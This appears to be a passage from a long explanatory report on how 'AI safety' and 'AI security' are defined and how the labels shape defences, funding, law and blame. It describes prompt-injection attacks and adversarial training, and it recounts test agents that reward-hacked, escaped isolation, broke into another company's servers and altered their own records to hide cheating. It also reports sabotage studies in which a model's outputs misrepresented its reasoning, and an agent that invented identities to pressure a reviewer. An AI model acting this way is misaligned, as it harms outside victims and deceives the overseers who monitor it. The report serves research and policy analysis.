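Developers can build the minimax problem into training by having an attacker and a defender learn together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this. The attacking model could edit one thing the defender would read, such as a search result, and earned a reward if the defender obeyed it. The defender earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Early in training, the attacker told the defender to ignore its previous instructions, but later it wrote text that imitated the defender's reasoning. In a controlled comparison, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

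OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. In an exercise that was not part of the training, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts on the new model succeeded. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved", and a better attacker might succeed more often.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. They had teams of AI agents share notes while searching for texts that would make a model use an unrelated tool. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios when weaker Gemini models ran the attack with up to 150 tries per scenario. When Argon ran the attack against itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in only 66 when the limit rose to 320 tries.

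The unrelated actions were mostly harmless, and the team had switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often criminals would succeed against a Google product. But they show that a resistance rate means little unless we also know the attacker's ability and number of tries.

### Attackers with limited budgets

Real attackers don't have unlimited tries. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that worst-case reasoning does not fit ordinary online financial crime. With two billion users and perhaps two million attackers, there are too few attackers for every user to face one who never gives up. If every user did, it would be hard to explain why most people ignore security advice yet rarely come to harm.

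Herley also points out that if a defence must stop every attack to be worth anything, then almost every individual measure is worthless, because some other attack always remains. Nobody could then say which of two imperfect measures was better.

For a criminal who wants money, Herley replaces unlimited motivation with a condition:

> E{*G*} − *C* > 0

*G* is the gain from an attack, E{*G*} is the average gain over all attacks, including failed ones, and *C* is the cost. The cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Turning access into money is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse many fraudulent transfers, for example, so a thief with stolen passwords also needs people willing to move the money on.

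In the invented example, suppose each of the 1,000 daily failures earns the attacker 50 cents and the operation costs $300 a day, leaving a daily profit of $200. If a defence stops half the failures, daily income falls from $500 to $250, which no longer covers the cost, and an attacker who only wants money gives up. The same defence might only halve the accident rate. An imperfect defence can therefore reduce attacks by more than it reduces accidents, which is the opposite of what happened when the engineers removed 990 of the 1,000 triggers.

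Evidence from mass attacks on ordinary software supports the idea that cost restrains attackers. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that because new attacks are expensive to develop, mass attackers would mostly use one weakness per version of a program, prefer those that were easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that although a dog's name may occasionally unlock a bank account, learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

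Once attackers weigh costs, a defender can go back to minimising an expected loss:

> Choose *d* to minimise Σ *q*(*a* | *d*) × *L*(*d*, *a*), added up over all inputs *a* in *A*.

The new symbol, *q*(*a* | *d*), is the probability that an attacker uses input *a* when the system has design *d*. In the safety formula, *P*(*x*) describes ordinary use and stays roughly the same when engineers change the design, but the attacker's choices can change as soon as the design does. Defenders can use an accident rate to estimate *P*, but it gives them almost no information about *q*.

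*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. When attacks were very cheap, the defender did best by putting all extra spending into faster recovery. The expected time under the attacker's control was then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 when the extra spending went only into finding weaknesses. When attacks cost at least 32 times as much, the existing defences were enough to deter the attacker. The best defence in this model therefore depends on the attacker's costs, which a real defender usually has to guess.

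These costs may also be falling. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and developing a way to exploit it. Criminals have mostly ignored programs with few users because that cost is high. Language models that do this work cheaply could make those programs worth attacking. Years without attacks on a small company's agent would therefore be weak evidence that it will stay safe.

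Worst-case reasoning is useful where the loss would be intolerable or the attacker is not after money. Herley accepts it for systems that need very high assurance. But on its own it can justify almost any decision. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects that it ignores probability and considers only half of the cost-benefit comparison. A nuclear plant might melt down, but a country that doesn't build one might run short of power, so worst-case reasoning supports both building the plant and not building it.

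### When accident estimates fail

An accident rate predicts future accidents only to the extent that future conditions match past ones. Summer Yue's trial on a small mailbox did not predict the deletions in her real inbox. If the size of the real inbox was the cause, more trials on the small one would not have revealed the problem. The distribution of inputs had changed even though no adversary was involved.

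Williams and colleagues made a large forecasting error even with recent data from real users. They predicted that "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was mostly because the simulation did not reproduce the real software environment accurately, not because users had changed what they asked. Better engineering could fix much of that error. Estimates of attacks have the further problem that publishing a defence can change what attackers do.

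### Cheap measures that attackers can bypass

A team that thinks only about determined attackers may also discard measures that prevent many accidents. Qi and colleagues warn of this and cite image-recognition research in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still helped models handle ordinary distortions in pictures. Refusal training is likewise still useful against accidents, even though jailbreaks can bypass it. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

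The design firm's owner could add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to archive old messages and never delete them. A hidden instruction in a stranger's email might make the assistant ignore that line, so the line would do badly in an adaptive test. But it would take little effort to add, and it would probably have saved the contract thread on Monday.

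## Cases the definitions do not sort cleanly

The intent test classifies a case by whether an adversary meant the harm, and the protected-object test classifies it by whether the harm fell on the AI system or the world outside it. Both tests clearly classify a stolen model or a cancelled doctor's appointment. They less clearly classify a user who talks a model out of a refusal, a model that obeys a stranger's email, and a model that breaks into another company's computers while its developer is testing it. The label matters in these cases because it influences who has to fix the problem and how they judge whether they have fixed it.

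### A user who jailbreaks a model

Security in the narrow sense involves both an intent to subvert the system and an intent to cause harm, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a developer trains a model not to explain how to build a bomb, and a user keeps rewording the request until it does. This looks like a security problem under the intent test, since the user deliberately got round a safeguard. A terrorist who does this has both intents, while a student who wants to impress a friend only means to beat the safeguard. The developer often can't tell them apart, because they may type the same words. A firm owner who has an email assistant write false invoices means harm but may have no safeguard to beat. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area and cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of the harmful behaviour that casual users can provoke.

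Under the protected-object test, the jailbreak is a security failure as soon as the model fails to refuse, and also a safety failure if someone builds the bomb. Critics point out that the bomb-making instructions from jailbroken models are naive and impractical, so they pose little danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, and that breaking it is a security failure even if the answer is useless. They want researchers to study attacks on guardrails separately from the resulting harm, because the harm is likely to grow as models become more capable.

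That reply relies on a 2024 prediction that has come true in computer security. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models, whose refusals it had weakened for a test, had found unknown flaws in real software and broken into another company's systems. Nobody had jailbroken the models, but the result gives some idea of what a user might get by jailbreaking a similar one. It is much weaker evidence about bombs, where useful help requires different knowledge.

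A guardrail can also block legitimate requests. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff asked commercial models to analyse records of the attack, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff used a downloadable model on their own computers instead. A developer who judged guardrails only by how rarely they were bypassed would have counted those blocked requests as successes.

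A developer who treats jailbreaks as a security problem will keep attacking its own guardrail and fix any reliable way past it, even if the answers so far have been harmless. A developer who treats them as a safety problem will estimate how much each answer adds to what people could already find, and concentrate on the few subjects where it adds a lot. The safety approach makes sense for a weakness confined to one harmless subject. It is riskier for a trick that works on many subjects, since a method discovered while asking for rude poems may also work on a request for help with a weapon.

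### A model that obeys a stranger's text

The design firm's assistant sent out the payroll file because the stranger wrote the instructions, the model followed them, and the assistant had permission to open the file and send it. The leak required all three, and either of the first two could be called the fault.

Deciding whom to blame is separate from deciding what to repair, as in the similar case of a clerk who pays a forged invoice. The police look for the forger, while the employer trains the clerk and starts requiring a second signature on large payments. The forger is guilty even though the clerk was careless, and the clerk still needs the training.

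Whether the model's poor judgement counts as misalignment depends on how it went wrong, which the owner cannot tell from the outgoing email. If the model mistook the stranger's sentence for part of the owner's request, it was still trying to do what it thought the owner wanted. If it recognised that the sentence came from a stranger and gave it priority anyway, its aims had departed from the owner's.

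Removing the attacker from the example helps separate the model's contribution from the attacker's. Suppose the inbox contains an old message in which one colleague asks another to forward the payroll file to the firm's former accountant, and the assistant forwards the file while summarising the thread. This is a safety failure under the intent test because nobody planted the message, but the model has made the same error of acting on text from someone who was not instructing it. A filter that looks for malicious instructions might let the colleague's message through. Better judgement in the model would help with both this message and a planted one. An attacker can cause the error on demand and choose the file and recipient.

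Only the model's developer can improve that judgement directly, as OpenAI tried to do by training GPT-5.6 against an attacking model. The company that builds an assistant around the model decides how to separate the owner's words from incoming mail, and whether ordinary software checks a file before it is sent. The firm's owner can only change settings and permissions, on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person.

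How people describe the fault therefore affects how they try to fix it. If they call the leak an attack, the product's builder and the owner will probably add filters and restrictions, but the model will be as easy to trick as before. If they call it bad judgement, the builder and owner may wait for the developer to release a better model, which a determined attacker may still be able to trick.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

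On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. No person had directed the attack, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were not deployed. OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. To measure the models' maximum capability, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that normally stop customers from using them for dangerous hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. A test version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers could also use, played a smaller part.

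The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to exploit and a hidden answer to retrieve from it. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for one another and reached the internet. At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' transcripts. They counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and about 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

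#### Who was harmed

Hugging Face suffered most of the known damage outside OpenAI. The agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and took a limited amount of private data. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of that data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

Fortune (2026) reported that another company, Modal Labs, said an OpenAI agent had accessed its systems too, and OpenAI confirmed that its models had entered four accounts on four public services. The agents in the test also caused an outage in OpenAI's own internal software and later gained administrator control of a group of its research computers, though OpenAI says they did not affect customer data.

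#### What the two tests make of it

The break-in is a safety failure under the intent test because no human meant to harm Hugging Face. Yet the agents searched for weaknesses, tried another approach when one failed, and altered records of their own actions to hide cheating. A person who did these things would be an adversary. An adversary is usually defined as "someone" who looks for weaknesses, which implies a human. If the definition included software, the break-in would be a security failure.

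The incident began as an accident at OpenAI, but it was an attack on Hugging Face, which needed much the same defence as if someone had intended it. Hugging Face could not have predicted it from a record of past accidents, because the agents were looking for any input that would get them in.

Under the protected-object test, the break-in's classification depends on whose system needs protection. For OpenAI, it was a safety failure because its models had damaged Hugging Face, which was part of the outside world. Hugging Face was protecting its own servers from an intruder, which is ordinary security work.

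The companies' descriptions varied in much the same way. Hugging Face called the event an intrusion and reported it to the police. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI published its first statement under the heading "Security" and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". Three days later, a spokesperson called it an important moment for AI safety in a comment to Forlini (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). By 26 August, when the facts of the same event were clearer, OpenAI was describing the models' actions as misaligned and warning that similar models could cause a loss of control.

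#### Why the models did it

OpenAI's investigation found that a primary cause of the incident was reward hacking, meaning that the agents tried to cheat on their tasks. They were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. The agents that drove the incident also had very large allowances for reasoning, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

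The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI first thought they wanted to steal the answers, but METR and Redwood Research found that they could already produce those by cheating. They lacked a way to convince the scorer that they had solved the tasks properly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents reached their answers, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' results.

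This motive would have been hard for Hugging Face to anticipate. A defender estimating what criminals stand to gain would think of customer data or something to sell, and probably not of the scoring rules of another company's test. The agents in fact gained nothing, although they assumed otherwise in their written reasoning.

Training had probably made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the surrounding system became more common as the run went on, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what happened in the test, and a retrospective review of one incident can't establish much more.

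#### What the labels changed

OpenAI had an earlier chance to find the problem. On 4 July the agents' activity caused the outage in its internal software, and the next day the company opened a security incident. The security team closed a known route to greater access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the software. The rebuild also happened to erase the agents' message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

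Another team had seen an agent using the first board in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not realise what it meant. OpenAI does not blame the word "security" for this, and the warning may not have reached the right people. Still, the repairs fitted the label, because they removed ways of getting in but did nothing about the models' tendency to look for them.

OpenAI has since responded with both security and alignment measures. The security measures include more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and continual simulated attacks on its own barriers. For alignment, it is rewarding models for recognising when a task is broken or impossible and then asking for help or stopping. It is also training them to stay within their permissions on long jobs and to distrust unauthorised instructions.

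During the incident, one agent concluded in its written reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents that read the board declined to take part. Like the email assistant, the agent that continued gave a message authority it did not have, although no human stranger was involved. Training agents to distrust instructions would help both here and against planted emails.

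OpenAI classes monitoring of the models' written reasoning as a security measure, although the monitors look for misaligned behaviour. It already monitored much of its internal work this way, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Isolation might have stopped the agents even if they kept trying to cheat, and better training might have kept them from trying even with weak isolation. Neither has a good enough record to rely on alone.

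Because the safeguards were reduced, the incident is limited evidence about the agents customers use. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. That is one company's measurement on one unusual test, and the remaining rate may not be negligible. Still, the result suggests that using this break-in to estimate how often deployed agents attack other companies would be a serious mistake.

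#### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines said the agent had gone rogue, including Cameron's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that this language takes pressure off the company. Cools said that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University emphasised that the models had apparently carried out the attack by themselves, with more autonomy than any earlier language model used for hacking.

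Part of this disagreement is about what "rogue" means. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word because the model had cheated to complete a task it had been given. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model had developed malicious goals. Both descriptions fit a model that pursues its assigned goal by unacceptable means.

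The claim that the models merely followed instructions is harder to defend. Forlini points out that OpenAI's August report did not include the exact prompt, so readers can't check the instructions. But in one extract OpenAI published from the agents' reasoning, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, then cited the goal as a reason to continue.

Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the incident was a failure of corporate control, and that OpenAI's account of it doubled as an advertisement for powerful models. She worries that the "rogue" story will lead to the wrong laws. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the US Congress proposed requiring large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. Klonick says a shutdown power addresses the problem of a machine that is too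 powerful, whereas the problem here was a company that had disabled its safeguards and exposed someone else to harm. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of tests, and clear liability when outsiders are hurt.

The August findings support much of this criticism. OpenAI had not run its usual monitors and had missed warning signs for weeks. But Klonick's conclusion that someone "left the door open" is too simple, because the agents used previously unknown flaws and training had encouraged them to look for shortcuts. A shutdown power would also have been of little use until 19 July, when an alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests. The worst of the attack on Hugging Face had ended about six days earlier.

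Whether the law treats the break-in as an attack or an accident affects who is liable. Hacking offences often require a person to act knowingly, as the security researcher Marcus Hutchins noted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, and no person knew this attack was happening. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law, because the relevant Act, which dates from 1990, fits less easily if the fault was negligence or recklessness in containing a system. California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to KQED.

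A lawsuit in California may settle part of this. In September, a non-profit group asked a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the group relies on the state's anti-hacking law and cites a statute that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI says the case is without merit. If the statute applies as the group claims, OpenAI could not defend itself by calling the model "rogue".

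### Ngo's case for dropping the divide

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks people should stop dividing AI threats into misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, he argues that the division made sense when AI was a tool people used. As AI systems become agents, misusing one increasingly means telling it to do something harmful on its own. A misaligned agent might do the same thing without being told. The two cases would then differ only in how they started, which may not be the most useful way to classify them.

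Ngo gives a technical and a political argument. The technical one is that work against either threat often helps with the other:

- Developers watch a model's behaviour for misalignment and its users' behaviour for misuse, and much of the same monitoring equipment serves for both.
- A model that behaves well until it changes its aims is hard to detect for much the same reason as a model with a backdoor, because in both cases some unknown input produces a sudden change.
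- A hidden message with which one AI leads another to do harm works like a jailbreak, except that a human usually writes the jailbreak.

Ngo's political argument is that the size and position of the actors involved matter more than whether a human or an AI is in charge. If terrorists are the main biological threat, governments might want to restrict openly available models. If the threat comes from states, which will have capable models anyway, open models might be valuable for defence. A misaligned model also poses different dangers on an isolated server, in a product with a million users and throughout a major country's armed forces. Ngo therefore proposes the category of a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately. He argues that for most purposes, nobody needs to know which of them is in control.

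The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this. When Hugging Face first announced it, the company did not know who was responsible, or whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. These steps made sense whether a criminal or a misaligned model had started the attack. The case of the agent that obeyed another agent's go-ahead is also close to Ngo's comparison of messages between AIs to jailbreaks.

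How the attack began mattered much more once OpenAI had identified its models as the source. If a customer had ordered the attack, OpenAI could have closed the account and the police could have pursued the customer. Training the model not to cheat on impossible tasks would have achieved little, since the model would have been doing what its user asked. But nobody had ordered it, so OpenAI had to change the training and the tests. Preventing another attack usually requires considering how the first one began, even though a victim can often ignore this while containing it.

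It is also unclear whether these agents would count as a misaligned coalition. Some of them gathered access and credentials for the group's general use, which looks like seeking power, but they were trying to pass a test. Ngo offered the idea as a provocation rather than a finished classification. It applies most clearly to organised threats in which humans and AIs work together. It does not cover the assistant that deleted a contract thread while tidying an inbox, because no one was seeking power.

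## What changes when governments say security

Governments often use "security" to mean *national security*, the protection of a state and its citizens from threats such as foreign attack, terrorism and serious crime. This differs from the security of an AI system, which depends on whether an adversary can subvert it. The email that made the design firm's assistant leak the payroll file breached the assistant's security but did not threaten national security. A chatbot that helps a terrorist with a chemical weapon does threaten national security, even if nobody has tampered with the chatbot.

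National security can also include accidents, since a misaligned agent that shut down a power grid would harm the public as much as an intruder who did the same. Whether a government will study unintended harm therefore depends on the official remit and the work people do under it, rather than on the word "security". Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept much the same organisation.

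### Britain renames its institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI at a Paris summit.

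Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

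The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the department was dealing with those through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI.

The specific threats in the letter all involve a person who means harm, but a later passage kept misalignment within the remit. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, Kyle wrote that risks might come from malicious people and also "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them.

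The new name also changed what "security" meant at the institute. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the institute's definitions of AI safety and AI security were compatible with their own, in which security means protecting the AI system. But Kyle's letter is mostly about protecting the country from people who use AI. The institute still studies attacks on AI systems, such as jailbreaks, but someone who knew only the earlier definition could easily misread the new name.

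### The critics and the government's reply

Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change" and told Parliament in a written statement that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start.

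This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's original aims, which included bias, but it may fairly describe the institute's work. AISI, as the institute is known under both names, lists its blog posts with short summaries, and none from the year before the renaming mentions bias. Most are about tests of what models can do, the safeguards on them, and tools for testing. The government may have removed a subject that the institute had promised to study but had done little work on.

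Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, was still "deeply concerned". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle answered that other parts of the department would handle them. That division of labour is reasonable, but a programme that supports solutions to bias does not replace a team that can test the newest models before release.

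Fortune (2025) instead asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on AI getting out of control. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, had the same worry. Its *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) compares focusing only on misuse to checking who is flying an aeroplane without checking whether the aeroplane is safe. It warns that a model could malfunction while helping to run a water system, an electricity grid or a financial market. The group published this on the day of the announcement, before Kyle's letter acknowledged risks from the models themselves.

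The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, feared that a focus on national security could make the country less secure. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), noted that companies were bringing their models into defence work even though attackers could exploit flaws in the models or extract sensitive training data. If officials wanted the military to have AI quickly, systems that were not ready might pass superficial checks done "under the banner of security". Khlaaf wanted independent evaluations, insulated from partnerships with industry, but Kyle's statement described such partnerships as the basis of the UK institute's work, because they let the government test new models.

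### What the institute has studied since

A month after the renaming, AISI was hiring for its Safeguards Analysis team, which works on misuse, and for its Control and Alignment teams, which work on loss of control. The Control team studies how to stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries, while the Alignment team studies how to build systems that don't try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes the actions both approaches are meant to prevent as risks to "our collective security". Under this wording, misalignment is a security problem because of its possible consequences, even without an adversary.

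AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, listed six areas of risk. Three were about the misuse of AI, in cyberattacks, science and crime. The other three were autonomous systems, the effects on society as AI spreads, and AI's ability to manipulate or influence people. The institute had therefore kept much of its interest in social effects, but not its interest in bias.

#### Research on unintended behaviour

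The institute published about 40 blog posts between January and late October 2026, and at least nine were mainly about misalignment, cheating, unsanctioned actions or how to oversee models. In the year before the renaming, only a few posts dealt with loss of control. Published research on unintended behaviour appears to have grown, although blog posts do not show budgets or staff numbers.

One of the 2026 studies, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, placed four of Anthropic's Claude models in 297 simulated scenarios as researchers inside an AI company. None started sabotage unprompted. AISI then gave the models a history in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

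When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that the earlier reasoning had discussed, its outputs did not match its reasoning in 65% of cases, usually because they presented the work as harmless. The researchers could not explain this. All the models could also tell the test scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have avoided unprompted sabotage partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

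The institute had an accident of its own in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The testers had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

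No one had told the agent to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt had made the challenge look impossible in some runs, but the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had the instructions it needed. The institute's security staff discovered the incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The institute responded with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. It is analysing the case as both a cybersecurity problem and an alignment problem. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unsanctioned attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

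#### Money for alignment research

The evidence from funding is less clear. The institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and more than 800 applicants had competed for the first 60 grants, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total is a poor measure of the British government's own commitment because it includes money from companies, charities and other governments, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

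In February AISI said applications for another funding round would open in the summer. By August its *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. This could mean less money for alignment research or only a different way of distributing it.

So far, the fear that the institute would ignore malfunctioning AI has not come true. The critics were right about bias, which none of the posts since the renaming appears to address. The closest are studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and why they tell users what they want to hear.

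### The American institute drops both words

The United States also had an AI Safety Institute, inside the standards body NIST. Its scope was disputed from the beginning. Qi and colleagues mention a panel at which some speakers objected to expanded definitions of AI safety, while others replied that the institute needed a broad scope to meet its safety goals.

The Center for AI Policy thought Washington might copy the British name. Instead, in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", but the department's examples of risks for CAISI to study resembled Kyle's: cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British and American bodies still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, could carry out cyberattacks.

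NIST has also changed how it uses the words "safety" and "security". Its 2023 framework for managing AI risk treated them as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. It referred organisations to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's cybersecurity framework for security. But NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security covers misaligned behaviour that threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability, even when there is no attacker.

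The American work on agent security therefore covers only some misaligned behaviour. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice would probably not count, because every file stays private, intact and available. The document is also only a request for comments and does not oblige anyone to test for misalignment.

### How the word affects money, rules and blame

Qi and colleagues give several examples of how the distinction affects decisions outside AI laboratories. The National Science Foundation's funding programme on safe learning systems left out defences against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a programme specifically for them. A project on a weakness that both causes accidents and lets attackers in would have fitted neither programme neatly.

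Under the original American safety rules for medical devices, a company could assess how an insulin pump might malfunction without considering whether someone might hack it, and cybersecurity requirements had to be added later. A security remit can create the opposite gap if officials concentrate on attackers and overlook failures that happen without one.

#### Liability

The distinction may also affect who pays for harm. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. The first releases a model with no guardrails and could be liable if the model fails and hurts someone. The second follows best practice, but a user deliberately bypasses its guardrails and uses the model to hurt someone. In that case, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

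Companies can also argue that nobody has established what adequate protection looks like, since researchers keep breaking the available safeguards. Qi and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who found it unclear what standard of reasonable care would apply to the operational security of AI. A company therefore has some reason to describe a failure as an attack, because that directs attention to the attacker. But Qi and colleagues stress that this law is unsettled, and the legal defence should weaken as the industry agrees on basic precautions. For example, if every competing email assistant asked before sending files to strangers, a company whose product did not ask would find it harder to blame only the attacker.

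#### Negotiations in other languages

Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each use one word for both safety and security. This complicated nuclear talks, and Qi and colleagues think it could cause similar trouble in negotiations over AI. American officials might propose an "AI safety" agreement meant to include defence against attackers, while their counterparts, used to having separate arrangements for nuclear safety and security, might expect it to cover only accidents. The British renaming adds to the confusion, since a Chinese translator could reasonably use the same words for the institute's old and new names. Negotiators would do better to list the subjects they mean, such as testing whether agents exceed their permissions or protecting models from theft.

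### Chatbot harms and the limits of a security remit

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. They also complain about bad tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data.

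The states attribute some of these harms to ChatGPT's design. They allege that OpenAI made it overly agreeable and had it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Courts have not yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

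Most of the alleged harms to users, such as a chatbot agreeing with someone's paranoid beliefs, can happen without anyone hijacking the chatbot, stealing anything or threatening the state. A body that studied only weapons, cyberattacks and crime would have no obvious reason to look for such harms, though it would have reason to study the allegation that ChatGPT helped people plan violent attacks, because that is misuse.

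Britain's institute might notice some of the other harms too. Its agenda includes AI that manipulates people, and in April 2026 it published research on how the wording of a question affects how likely a model is to flatter the user. But it prioritizes risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Bad advice to one patient does not meet that standard, although the same fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users might.

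The suits also raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tested its agents. OpenAI first announced the break-in under the heading "Security", and it is now part of a case about whether the company's products are safe.

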